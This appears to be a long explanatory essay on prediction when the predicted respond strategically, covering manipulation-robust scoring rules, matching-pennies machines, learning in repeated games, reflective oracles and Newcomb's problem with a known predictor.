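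The standard rule for income added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.065 cents for each text received. The robust rule added 0.542 cents for each outgoing call but subtracted only 0.107 cents for each text sent, because texts are very easy to manipulate. It gave no weight to incoming texts and subtracted 0.121 cents for each evening text, which people found somewhat harder to change.

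The researchers measured accuracy by comparing what each person received with what the rule was supposed to pay someone with that person's real characteristics. The table gives the root mean squared error across all the outcomes they tried, such as income, intelligence and marital status.

| | Rule secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

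Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The disclosed robust rule had an error only 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule (standard error 4.2 points). When participants knew the rule, the robust rule did better than the standard one by 51 cents (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 19 cents and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.495).

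Participants who didn't know the rule had the same incentive to influence it, but only about 39% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75% among participants who knew the rule. Most of the individual estimates are too imprecise to be reliable, but the overall difference suggests that people need to know roughly how a predictor works before they can manipulate it.

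The rules were weak predictors to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say in an online appendix that they favoured outcomes for which the two rules differed clearly, and that these outcomes may be more sensitive to manipulation than most. The robust rule might therefore help less elsewhere. Their model predicted the error of the disclosed robust rule well ($4.02) but greatly overestimated the harm from disclosing the standard rule, predicting an error of $7.78.

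### Secrecy or disclosure

Both rules in the Kenyan experiment did better when they were secret. But each challenge lasted only a week, so participants had little chance to learn a secret rule. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy isn't a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the results. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the company SCHUFA's secret credit score.

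"Strategic Classification in the Dark" studies agents who learn a secret rule almost correctly. It defines the "price of opacity" as the rule's error rate when agents respond to their own estimate of it, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. A small mistake in the estimate can make this difference surprisingly large.

In the 100-person example, a public cut-off of 60 leads to no errors. Suppose Jury keeps it secret, and people infer from their friends' results that the cut-off is 58. Those with 48 to 57 points buy just enough to reach 58, those with 58 or 59 do nothing, and all of them fail. The real and imagined cut-offs give different results for only two scores, but Jury now rejects ten qualified people, so the price of opacity is ten percentage points. If people think the cut-off is 62 instead, the only qualified people Jury rejects are the two with 50 and 51 points,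 who give up. Those with 60 and 61 buy points they don't need.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that when keeping a rule secret changes someone's result, that person is rejected but would have passed if the rule were public. In their experiments with data on loan requests, secrecy could greatly increase classification error (the "price of opacity"), and it disproportionately harmed people with few social connections. This makes sense if people learn the rule from the results of others they know.

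Secrecy can also make a predictor more accurate. If the cut-off is 50, publishing it lets ten unqualified people through. But if Jury keeps it secret and people guess 48, those with 38 to 47 points stop at 48 and fail, and Jury gets every case right. Ghalme and colleagues likewise found cases where the price of opacity is negative. Secrecy seems more likely to help a rule that makes no allowance for manipulation than one that does, because a rule that allows for manipulation relies on qualified people knowing how much they need to raise their scores.

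The Kenyan results support this only in part. Disclosure hurt the standard rule more, but the robust rule also did better when it was secret. One reason may be that payments rose smoothly with each call or text, so a participant who slightly misjudged the rule lost a few cents. With a cut-off, a person who misjudges it by two points can lose everything.

When a predictor changes its rule over time, agents who can't see the current rule may respond to earlier ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies agents who respond to a weighted average of past rules. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the older rules keep. Compared with full disclosure, secrecy can multiply the limit on the predictor's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9. This is a worst-case result, so secrecy might cause far fewer extra mistakes with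 ordinary applicants.

A predictor can also disclose part of its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), it can narrow the list of rules that agents think possible, as long as the true rule stays on the list. Suppose Jury's cut-off is 50, but Jury says only that it is either 50 or 90, and people think both equally likely. As far as they know, reaching 50 points gives only half a chance of passing, so it is worth at most 0.5 to them, and only people with at least 45 points will pay for it. The number of unqualified people who pass falls from ten to five. But qualified people with 85 to 89 points now spend money to reach 90, although they would pass anyway. With many possible rules, finding the best list to publish is NP-hard.

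*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) lets the predictor decide how ambiguous to be, within a regulator's limits, and examines when it would choose to be transparent for its own benefit. Jury would have a reason to be transparent in the 100-person example, since it makes no mistakes if everyone knows the cut-off is 60. It could also make no mistakes with a secret cut-off of 50, but only while people kept underestimating it.

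## Random choice and players who learn to predict each other

A secret rule for choosing moves helps a player only until an opponent works it out. If the player instead chooses at random, for example by flipping a coin, they can reveal the whole method, because an opponent who knows the odds still can't predict how the coin will land.

Morgenstern's example of Holmes and Moriarty shows why a player might want this. Sherlock Holmes takes a train from London towards Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent, and Professor Moriarty is chasing him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But if Moriarty foresees that and goes to Canterbury too, Holmes should stay on the train. Moriarty can foresee that as well, and each man can always take the reasoning one step further.

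### Odds that an opponent can know

If Holmes cares only about avoiding Moriarty, the two are playing matching pennies. In this game, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ.

If Holmes tosses a fair coin to choose his station, Moriarty catches him half the time, whichever station Moriarty picks. Holmes might well pay for a coin if he didn't have one. Knowing about the coin doesn't help Moriarty unless he can see how it lands, and the randomised forecasts that stay calibrated depend on the same condition. If Moriarty tosses a coin too, Holmes can't escape more than half the time, whichever station he picks. Each man's mixed strategy is then a best reply to the other's, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. Neither man gains by thinking one step further, so the regress stops.

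The right odds are not always 50-50. Suppose that being caught costs Holmes 2 points at either station, escaping through Dover gains him 1, and escaping at Canterbury gains him nothing. Moriarty wants Holmes's score to be as low as possible. Holmes should then go to Dover with probability 40% and get off at Canterbury with probability 60%. His average score is

- 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 0 = −0.8 if Moriarty goes to Dover;
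- 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.8 if Moriarty goes to Canterbury.

Moriarty can't gain from knowing these odds, because they make both stations equally good for him. If Holmes used a fair coin instead, Moriarty could always go to Dover and limit Holmes to an average payoff of −1. So Holmes has to choose the odds that leave Moriarty indifferent, which requires knowing what each outcome is worth to Moriarty.

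Playing safe also means giving up the chance to exploit a weaker opponent. If Moriarty goes to Dover 70% of the time, a Holmes who tosses a coin escapes only half the time, while one who always gets off at Canterbury escapes 70% of the time. The blog post *what writing a failed rock paper scissors program taught me* (2025) describes equilibrium play as a worst case because it is all a player can do against an optimal opponent, whereas weaker opponents may be exploitable. But a player who tries to exploit them becomes more predictable.

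### How well people randomise

Most people are bad at making up random coin tosses. Poundstone, in *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior*, describes a 1937 American radio series that invited listeners to pick up random sequences by telepathy. The most popular guesses were right surprisingly often. Louis Goodfellow, a psychologist working on the series, realised that he could predict those guesses, because listeners favoured the same patterns whatever the panel in the studio was "sending". They guessed HHTHT almost thirty times as often as TTTTT. Ten of the fifteen sequences in the experiment also happened to be ones that listeners favoured. When Goodfellow later asked students, shoppers and businesspeople to make up five coin tosses, 78% of them started with heads.

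In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs each built a machine that played matching pennies against their colleagues. The machine won when the two choices matched. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) describe the rules both machines followed in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*.

Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations by whether it had won or lost the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won or lost the last play. For each situation, it kept a running count of whether repeating or changing would have won. If it had won its last two plays in a situation, it made the choice the count favored. If it had won one of them, it made that choice with probability 3/4, and if it had lost both, it chose at random. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (Tian, Li and colleagues,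 2019) reports that the machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays. That is only 53.3%, but more than six standard deviations above the half expected by chance, so luck can't plausibly explain it.

Shannon's machine used about half as many relays. It looked at the same eight situations from the opponent's side. If the opponent had done the same thing (repeated or changed) on the last two occasions, the machine predicted that they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* reproduces a passage from Shannon's 1953 memo, in which he wrote that the machine was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's method of play than to that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked out the equilibrium strategy. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins at a guessing game by judging how clever his opponent is.

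When the two machines played each other, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues later simulated ten games of 200 plays between them, and Shannon's machine won every game, by 112.8 to 87.2 on average. Their own program, which searches the opponent's whole history for the longest pattern that matches the latest plays, beat both machines by a similar margin.

Tian and colleagues based a program on the reasoning of Holmes and Moriarty. In their model, a player at level 0 expects the opponent to repeat the last choice. A player at level 1 expects a level 0 opponent, a player at level 2 expects a level 1 opponent, and so on. Since there are only two choices, the moves repeat every four levels, so a player at level 4 makes the same move as one at level 0. The program estimated how each person's level tended to change after a win or a loss.

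Thirty volunteers played 150 rounds against this program and another 150 against one that chose at random, without knowing that the programs differed. The first program beat 27 of them. A program choosing by coin flip would on average beat about 14, draw with one or two and lose to the rest. The random program's average score stayed close to zero, as expected from the theory.

Bocharov, Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models*, predicted people's next choice between 0 and 1 with about 64% accuracy. Their predictors did best with 100 to 150 earlier choices to learn from. The 64% accuracy is much higher than Hagelbarger's 53.3%, but Bocharov and colleagues tested their predictors on recorded sequences, so nobody could notice a losing streak and change their play. A handful of people chose so randomly that no predictor did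 better than chance.

It isn't clear whether having an opponent makes people's choices more random. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018), a report on a physics experiment that needed unpredictable choices from volunteers, cites earlier research in which people showed fewer identifiable biases in competitive games that reward random choice. But Bocharov and colleagues saw little difference between sequences from people asked only to be as random as possible and sequences from a game with running winnings and losses.

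Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, looked for an effect of this kind in rock-paper-scissors. Nine people played 108 matches of 300 rounds, which gave 216 sequences of moves. The researchers scored each sequence by how few repeated patterns it contained. A few sequences from matches between people scored above 84, the highest score for anyone playing against a random-number generator. This is weak evidence, since the top score tends to rise as more sequences are collected. More informatively, when players often chose the move that beats their opponent's most frequent recent move, the opponent's later moves tended to be more evenly mixed, even after allowing for how mixed they were already. Punishing a habit may therefore help to break it, although Kim and colleagues say that only an experiment could establish the cause.

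### Beating a guessing program

Knowing a guessing program's rules can help a player much more than being good at randomising. A player with a copy of a deterministic program can feed it the moves so far, see what it will guess next, and choose the other side, winning every round. Scriven's avoider tries to do the same, but copying is easy here because the program doesn't have to simulate the player.

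Hagelbarger's and Shannon's machines sometimes chose at random, which partly protected them. But a player who knew the rules of Shannon's machine could still win three-quarters of the time. The table shows four visits to one of the eight situations. "Repeat" means the player makes the same choice as in the previous round.

| Player's last two actions in this situation | Machine | What the player should do | Chance of winning |
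|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat, repeat | Predicts a repeat | Change | 100% |
| Repeat, change | Guesses at random | Change | 50% |
| Change, change | Predicts a change | Repeat | 100% |
| Change, repeat | Guesses at random | Repeat | 50% |

After the fourth visit the cycle starts again. The same plan works separately in each situation, so the player wins 75% of rounds in the long run. A player can't do better, because every certain win breaks the pattern the machine relied on, and luck then decides the next visit to that situation. A program that always chose at random would hold the same player to 50%, but it couldn't gain an advantage over people who randomise badly.

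### Players who learn at the same time

Two players who meet repeatedly may each try to learn how the other plays. Economists have asked whether rational players would eventually predict each other well. In the usual model, each player starts with beliefs that assign a probability to each strategy the opponent might use over the whole series of games. The players update these beliefs by Bayes's rule after every round and always do what is best given their beliefs.

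In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if such players' starting beliefs contain a "grain of truth", they learn to predict each other and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. Beliefs contain a grain of truth when each player gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using.

The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the other player is also choosing a best reply to their own beliefs. Suppose Ann wins at matching pennies if the choices match, and Ben wins if they differ. Each believes the other is tossing a biased coin, and at first thinks every bias equally likely. After ten rounds, Ben has played heads six times and Ann four times. Ann estimates that Ben will play heads with probability 7/12 (58%), so she plays heads. Ben estimates that Ann will play heads with probability 5/12 (42%), so he plays heads too. Both are now certain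 to play heads, though each expected the other's choice to be close to a fair coin toss. Neither is using a biased coin, so neither player's beliefs include the other's actual strategy, and more rounds won't fix this.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that the problem extends beyond biased coins. No learning method can predict every possible opponent, because for any method there is a strategy that always takes whichever action the method gives the lower probability. The players' beliefs therefore have to favour a limited set of strategies, which Nachbar calls conventional, for example all the strategies that a program of a certain length could carry out.

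Nachbar requires the sets to be "neutral". Roughly, this means that they don't depend on the payoffs and treat both players alike. If a strategy is conventional, so are trivial variants of it, such as the one that swaps heads and tails, and for every conventional strategy that randomises there is a conventional strategy that makes one of its possible choices each time without randomising. Ideally, the players' beliefs would then have two properties:

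- **Prediction:** whichever conventional strategies the players use, each learns to predict the other.
- **Optimisation:** each player has a conventional strategy that is a best reply to their own beliefs.

For repeated matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many other games, no beliefs can have both properties for both players. For matching pennies, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take any conventional strategy for Ann that doesn't randomise.
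2. Ben has a conventional strategy that works out what Ann's strategy will do and chooses the other side. It is Ann's own strategy with heads and tails swapped.
3. Against this strategy Ann would lose every round, although she could break even on average by tossing a coin.
4. Ann's strategy can therefore be a best reply to her beliefs only if she is convinced that Ben won't use his. She must be so convinced that she would never learn to predict him if he did, which contradicts the prediction property.

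Randomising doesn't help, because if a random strategy is a best reply, so is each fixed strategy it might produce, and the argument applies to those.

In the example of programs with limited length, a player whose beliefs cover every program up to the limit needs a longer program to take full advantage of those beliefs, and the other player's beliefs don't cover that longer program. This resembles the race Lewis and Richardson described, in which each side needs to do slightly more calculation than the other.

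In the 1996 draft, Nachbar says the theorem shows only that caution and rationality don't guarantee success, not that failure is certain or even likely. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result to a wider set of conditions. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every conventional strategy. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where players gain by doing the same thing. That seems reasonable, since players in coordination games usually want the others to predict them.

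### When someone never learns

One might hope that players with better beliefs, or a cleverer way of learning, could avoid Nachbar's problem. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove that in some games no beliefs and no learning method are good enough. Their assumptions are:

- Two players repeat matching pennies for ever, or another game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives each action some probability.
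- Before they start, chance adds a small amount to each payoff or subtracts it, once and for all. The amounts come from a continuous range, and players know only their own payoffs.
- Both players are perfectly rational and see every move. They may be patient or impatient, but they can learn about each other only from the moves.

If the range of these amounts is small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and their play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. Here, a player learns to predict the other if the average error in its forecasts of the other's probabilities shrinks to zero, even if it can't predict the outcome of each random choice.

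The idea behind the proof is easiest to see if the players care only about the current round. Foster and Young credit James Jordan with the first argument of this kind, which he made in 1993.

1. Suppose both players predict well. If Ann were certain to play heads, Ben would foresee it and play tails, and Ann would foresee that and play tails herself. So someone has to randomise.
2. A rational player randomises only when both choices are worth exactly the same.
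3. A player's forecast depends only on the starting beliefs and the moves so far. By any given round there are only finitely many possible sequences of moves, and so only finitely many possible forecasts.
4. The payoffs come from a continuous range, so the chance that one of these forecasts makes both choices exactly equal is zero.

Suppose Ben gains $1.01 if he wins with heads and $1 if he wins with tails, and loses $1 if the choices match. He is indifferent between heads and tails only if Ann plays heads with probability 201/401, or about 50.12%. If the moves so far lead him to forecast a 50% chance that Ann plays heads, he expects heads to earn him half a cent more than tails, so he plays heads for certain. If Ann is a good predictor, she foresees this and plays heads too, so his forecast is badly wrong.

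Patient players are harder to analyse because they might follow elaborate, non-random patterns that the other player could predict. Foster and Young show that good prediction would still require both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, and that almost no payoffs would leave a player indifferent between actions for that long.

Foster and Young's theorem depends on players always taking the better option, however small the difference. If Ann and Ben each tossed a coin whenever the two choices were within a cent of each other, they could both correctly forecast 50%, and they would lose less than a cent a round. The theorem shows that perfect rationality can hinder prediction, but it doesn't rule out good predictions by nearly rational players. It implies that forecasts are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time, not necessarily in every round.

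An outside observer may also have an easier job than the players. Suppose each player assumes that the other will play heads as often as in the past, and chooses the best reply. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails then approach the equilibrium, even though neither player chooses at random. A forecast of 50% could be well calibrated here while missing the pattern of individual moves. This is why the theorem is compatible with Dean Foster's earlier proof with Vohra that a forecaster can always stay calibrated.

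### Answers at random

Ann and Ben might still fail to predict each other even if they knew everything about each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes two programs that play matching pennies, each with the other's source code and unlimited computing power. If each simulates the other, neither ever finishes. Giving both a device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs wouldn't help, because an opponent that can consult the device is no longer an ordinary program.

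Fallenstein and colleagues instead give the programs access to a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. For programs that are certain to finish with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
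- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

A "liar" program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If 1 − x were more than 50%, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then x would be 1, and the program would never output 1.
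- If 1 − x were less than 50%, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then x would be 0, and the program would always output 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so 1 − x must be exactly 50%. The oracle answers yes half the time, and the program outputs 1 half the time. If the program asked about 70% instead, the same reasoning would give x = 30%.

The contrary agent described at the start had no fixed point when it could choose only 0 or 1. With probabilities, its reaction function becomes g(x) = 1 − x, which has a fixed point at one half. The program contradicts the oracle's answer every time, but this doesn't break the oracle's rules, because the question was about a probability, not about what the program would do on this occasion.

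Agents can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose an agent must choose between actions 0 and 1, and scales its payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 1. It writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1)/2.

This is more than a half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is more than a half, and takes the action the answer indicates. The values may depend on other agents that consult the oracle in the same way, but no agent has to simulate another.

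Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. The oracle also fills a gap in the usual account of mixed strategies. Once Moriarty is indifferent between the stations, he has no reason of his own to choose the odds that keep Holmes indifferent, but the oracle's rules ensure that each player's odds keep the other indifferent.

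Some games have several equilibria, and there is an oracle for each one. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road. Under one oracle, both drive on the left. Under another, both drive on the right. Under a third, each chooses a side at random, and they collide half the time. The theory doesn't explain how the agents would come to share one of these oracles.

### Beliefs that contain the truth

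In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem in theory. If Ann gives some probability to every strategy that a program with access to the oracle could carry out, such a program could also carry out her best reply. If Ben's beliefs cover the same strategies and he also plays his best reply, each player gives some probability to the strategy the other is using.

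This doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem, because the set of strategies doesn't seem to be neutral in his sense. For every strategy that randomises, a neutral set must also include a version that doesn't. But a program can't detect when the oracle is answering at random, so it has no general way to replace those answers with a fixed choice.

Players whose beliefs include the truth may still play badly if they don't know what game they are in. A player may never try an action that looks bad, and so never find out that it is good. Leike and colleagues showed that agents do better if they pick one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, act on it for a while, and then pick again. These agents come close to a Nash equilibrium in any unknown game that a computer could run.

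The original oracle deals only with outputs of 0 and 1. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that a reflective oracle also exists for programs with any finite number of possible outputs. Like the one Leike and colleagues described, it is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of estimates that approach the oracle's probabilities but in general can't tell how close they are.

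A reflective oracle can't predict its own random answers, so nobody can use it to learn what the liar program will output on a particular run. It also can't reliably distinguish a probability of exactly 50% from a higher one. If it could, a program could use the oracle to check whether its own probability of outputting 1 was above 50%, and output 1 exactly when it wasn't. That probability would then be 100% if it was 50% or less, and 0% if it was more, which is impossible.

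The oracle doesn't solve the halting problem either. Its rules don't cover programs that might run forever, so its answers about them can be anything. Turing's argument also still applies, so no program with access to the oracle can tell whether each of the other programs with access to it halts.

No ordinary program can calculate the oracle's probabilities either, even to within 25 percentage points. If one could, the liar could run that program instead of asking the oracle and do the opposite of the likelier answer. The liar would then defeat the calculation, just as Nayakar and Srikanth's program R defeats the predictor it contains.

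## Newcomb's problem when the method of prediction is known

In most discussions of Newcomb's problem, the agent knows how often its predictor is right but not how it makes its predictions. Neal specifies the method. His main predictor is as ordinary as an opinion pollster, though it would need a lot of money and a willingness to act unethically. He then works out what an agent should believe if it knows some or all of what the predictor does.

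### How accurate the predictor has to be

Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the agent makes. The chance of finding the million is R for an agent that takes one box and 1 − R for one that takes both, so under EDT the choices are worth

- one box: 1,000,000 × R;
- both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − R).

Taking one box has the higher expected value when 2,000,000 × R is greater than 1,001,000, so R has to be above 0.5005. The threshold is this low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If it could hold only ten times as much, R would have to be above 0.55.

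The predictor may be better at recognising agents that take one box than agents that take both, or the reverse. If it is right with probability R₁ about the first kind and R₂ about the second, EDT favours taking one box when R₁ + R₂ is above 1.001. Neal wonders whether people who accept EDT would really take one box if R₁ were 0.2 and R₂ were 0.9. They would give up $1,000 for a box that is probably empty, but they would double their chance of getting $1 million, from 10% to 20%.

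Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks many people would still take one. A predictor can be right 60% or 70% of the time without special powers.

### Predicting by category

Neal's predictor sorts people into categories, such as people under 180 cm tall who were born in North America and have never taken a philosophy course. It measures how often people in each category take one box and uses this to predict what newcomers will do. The traits don't have to cause the choice. For example, height might help only because it correlates with sex.

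In his main example there are two categories, here called A and B. A contains 80% of people, of whom 5% would take one box. B contains the other 20%, of whom 55% would take one box. Out of 1,000 people, that gives:

| | Would take one box | Would take both boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Category B | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The obvious method is to predict both boxes for everyone in A and one box for everyone in B. The predictor is then right about 110 of the 150 people who take one box (73.3%) and 760 of the 850 who take both (89.4%). To make these two figures equal, it has to randomise. If it predicts one box for everyone in B, and also for each person in A with probability 13.9%, it is right about 77.0% of each group. This is the highest equal accuracy possible with these categories.

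This lowers the predictor's overall accuracy from 87% to 77%. It could reach 85% by predicting that everyone will take both boxes, but then the opaque box would always be empty, and EDT would favour taking both.

### An accuracy that survives its own announcement

To use this method, the predictor has to know how people choose when they think the predictor and the money are real. Asking them is unreliable because people often don't do what they say they would. Neal's solution is for the predictor to commit fraud by telling a sample of people that it is right, say, 70% of the time, and bribing others to vouch for this. It then watches what the sample does. If their choices would allow it to be right 70% of the time, it can start making real predictions, and its claim about its accuracy will be true from then on. Otherwise, it has to try a lower figure on new people.

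Announcing the predictor's accuracy may change how people choose. For example, people who hear "70%" might choose in ways that limit the predictor to 65%, people who hear "65%" might limit it to 60%, and so on down to 50%, which the predictor could achieve by tossing a coin. Neal calls an accuracy self-consistent if the predictor can still achieve it after announcing it.

Finding an accuracy figure that stays true once people hear it is like finding a public forecast of the price of wheat that comes true, but the predictor has an advantage over the economist because it can make deliberate mistakes. If people who hear "70%" turn out to be 77% predictable, it can make enough mistakes to be right exactly 70% of the time. So it only needs a figure that it can reach or beat, and Neal thinks there is very probably one above 0.5005. People who have less faith in the predictor may be more inclined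 to take both boxes, but he sees little reason for them to be harder to predict.

### An experiment with a pretended predictor

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) came close to carrying out the fraudulent stage of this plan. They first asked 40 people several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemma games, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Then they offered each person a Newcomb problem, with 20 points in one box and either 250 points or nothing in the other. They said a program from MIT had predicted the person's choice from the earlier answers. According to the instructions, 92% of people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both.

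Of the 40 participants, 65% took one box. According to the figures they had heard, one box was worth 230 points on average and both boxes 62.5, so most people chose as EDT recommends. But the program didn't exist, and Neal points out that the prize was worth only about a dollar, so people may not have thought very hard. Shafir and Tversky attributed the choice to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could affect the prediction, without believing that it can.

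Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that, using only the earlier answers, would have correctly predicted 70% of the people who took one box and 71% of those who took both. They picked the rule to fit these 40 people, so it would probably do worse with new ones. EDT could still favour taking one box if the rule were less accurate, because with these payoffs it does so if the two accuracies add up to more than 1.08, and here they add up to 1.41.

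People's choices may depend on how they think the predictor works. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* mentions a 1974 poll in which 74% of 652 *Scientific American* readers said they would take one box, and a 1979 experiment in which 17 of 19 people did. Its first study also found a majority for one box. But its second study, which did more to rule out the idea that a choice could influence an earlier prediction, found a majority for both boxes. Some people who take one box may therefore believe their choice can influence the prediction, and would take both if they knew more about the method.

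### What the agent may know

An agent could know up to five things about Neal's predictor:

1. which categories it uses;
2. what share of people is in each category;
3. which category the agent belongs to;
4. how often people in each category take one box;
5. the probability with which it predicts one box for each category.

The first, third and fifth are enough to end the disagreement between EDT and CDT. Suppose an agent knows that it belongs to category A. The predictor used nothing else about the agent, and filled the box with a probability of 13.9%. So

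P(million | one box, A) = P(million | both boxes, A) = 0.139.

Taking one box is then worth about $139,000 under EDT, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more. An agent that knows it belongs to B can be certain that the million is in the box, so EDT favours taking both boxes in either category.

An agent that knows everything except its own category is in a very different position, because its choice is evidence of which category it belongs to. Of the people who take one box, 73.3% are in B. Of those who take both, only 10.6% are. The chance of finding the million is therefore

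- 0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770 for an agent that takes one box;
- 0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.230 for an agent that takes both.

Under EDT, one box is now worth about $770,000 and both boxes about $231,000. People are unlikely to be this ignorant if the predictor uses age or birthplace, but could easily be if it uses brain volume or gene variants.

A story in *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) accidentally shows how easily an agent can know too much about its predictor. An oracle that is right 99% of the time asks a game-show contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Viger, Hoefer and Viger use the story to poke fun at people who take both boxes. But Neal points out that she knows what the oracle asked and that nearly all her fellow students favour taking both, so she can work out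 that the opaque box is empty and that she would get nothing by taking it alone.

Viger and colleagues favour taking one box because they think a rational person's choice belongs to the same process as the state of mind the predictor examined. They compare the choice to the follow-through in a golf swing, which comes after the ball has gone, though a golfer who plans to leave it out will hit the ball badly. The comparison might apply to a predictor that studies how someone reasons, but it doesn't fit an oracle that asks only what someone is studying, since the answer reveals nothing about how that particular student will follow through.

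### Partial knowledge

An agent may also know its own category but not how people in it tend to choose. Its own choice is then evidence about them. If it takes one box, other people in its category probably do too, and the predictor has probably found this out. Neal calculates what such an agent should believe about a predictor that is 70% accurate overall and uses two categories. In most of the calculations, the agent starts by treating every one-boxing rate as equally likely, then rules out rates that wouldn't allow 70% accuracy.

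- If the two categories are equally common, the agent should think the predictor is right with a probability of exactly 70%. Nothing distinguishes the categories, so it learns nothing useful from knowing its own.
- If one category contains 80% of people, its members should put the probability at 71.7%, and members of the smaller category at 63.1%.
- If the agent has no idea which category is more common, the answer is 70% again.
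- If the agent starts with firm views about how people in each category choose, its choice may be weak evidence. In the most extreme example, a member of the smaller category should think there is a 76.9% chance that the million is there if it takes one box, and a 71.3% chance if it takes both.

People also know things about themselves that the predictor ignores, such as whether they developed a headache while thinking. In one example, an agent with a trait that only 20% of people share should lower its estimate of the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 56.2%.

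Estimates this far from the predictor's real accuracy violate Neal's conditions for a proper Newcomb problem, but EDT and CDT can still recommend different choices. Even in the extreme example, one box is worth about $769,000 under EDT and both boxes about $714,000. EDT recommends taking one box in every case of partial knowledge in his tables. Knowing one's category often weakens the evidence one's choice gives about the prediction, but only knowing something close to the prediction itself removes that evidence.

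An agent can also infer the prediction from its own plans. Suppose half of all agents take one box with a probability of 80%, the other half do so with a probability of 20%, and the predictor can always tell the two kinds apart. The predictor will be right 80% of the time. But an agent that has settled on taking one box with a probability of 80% can infer that the opaque box is full before it randomises, and it would then do better to take both.

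### Eells, Pollock and the genetic test

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent already knows enough about itself for EDT to favour taking both boxes. He compared Newcomb's problem with an imaginary medical case in which smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smokers get cancer more often, but people who feel the desire already have that evidence about their genes and learn nothing more about them by smoking. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence". Eells thought that whatever explains the predictor's success must similarly affect a rational agent's choice through its beliefs and desires. If the agent knows what these are, it learns nothing new about the opaque box from its choice.

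Neal replies that all the agents in Newcomb's problem want money and believe the same things about the set-up. They differ in how they reach a decision, and an agent may find out which way it leans only by deciding. Eells had ruled this out by assuming that nothing of this kind could affect which decision rule a rational person uses. That would require everyone involved to be perfectly rational, but people have disagreed about the problem for 57 years. Perfectly rational people would all make the same choice, so predicting it would be trivial.

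The argument may still work for particular predictors. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, suggested that the people in Shafir and Tversky's experiment may have thought the program detected their initial inclinations. Anyone who believed this and noticed their own inclination should have taken both boxes, even under EDT.

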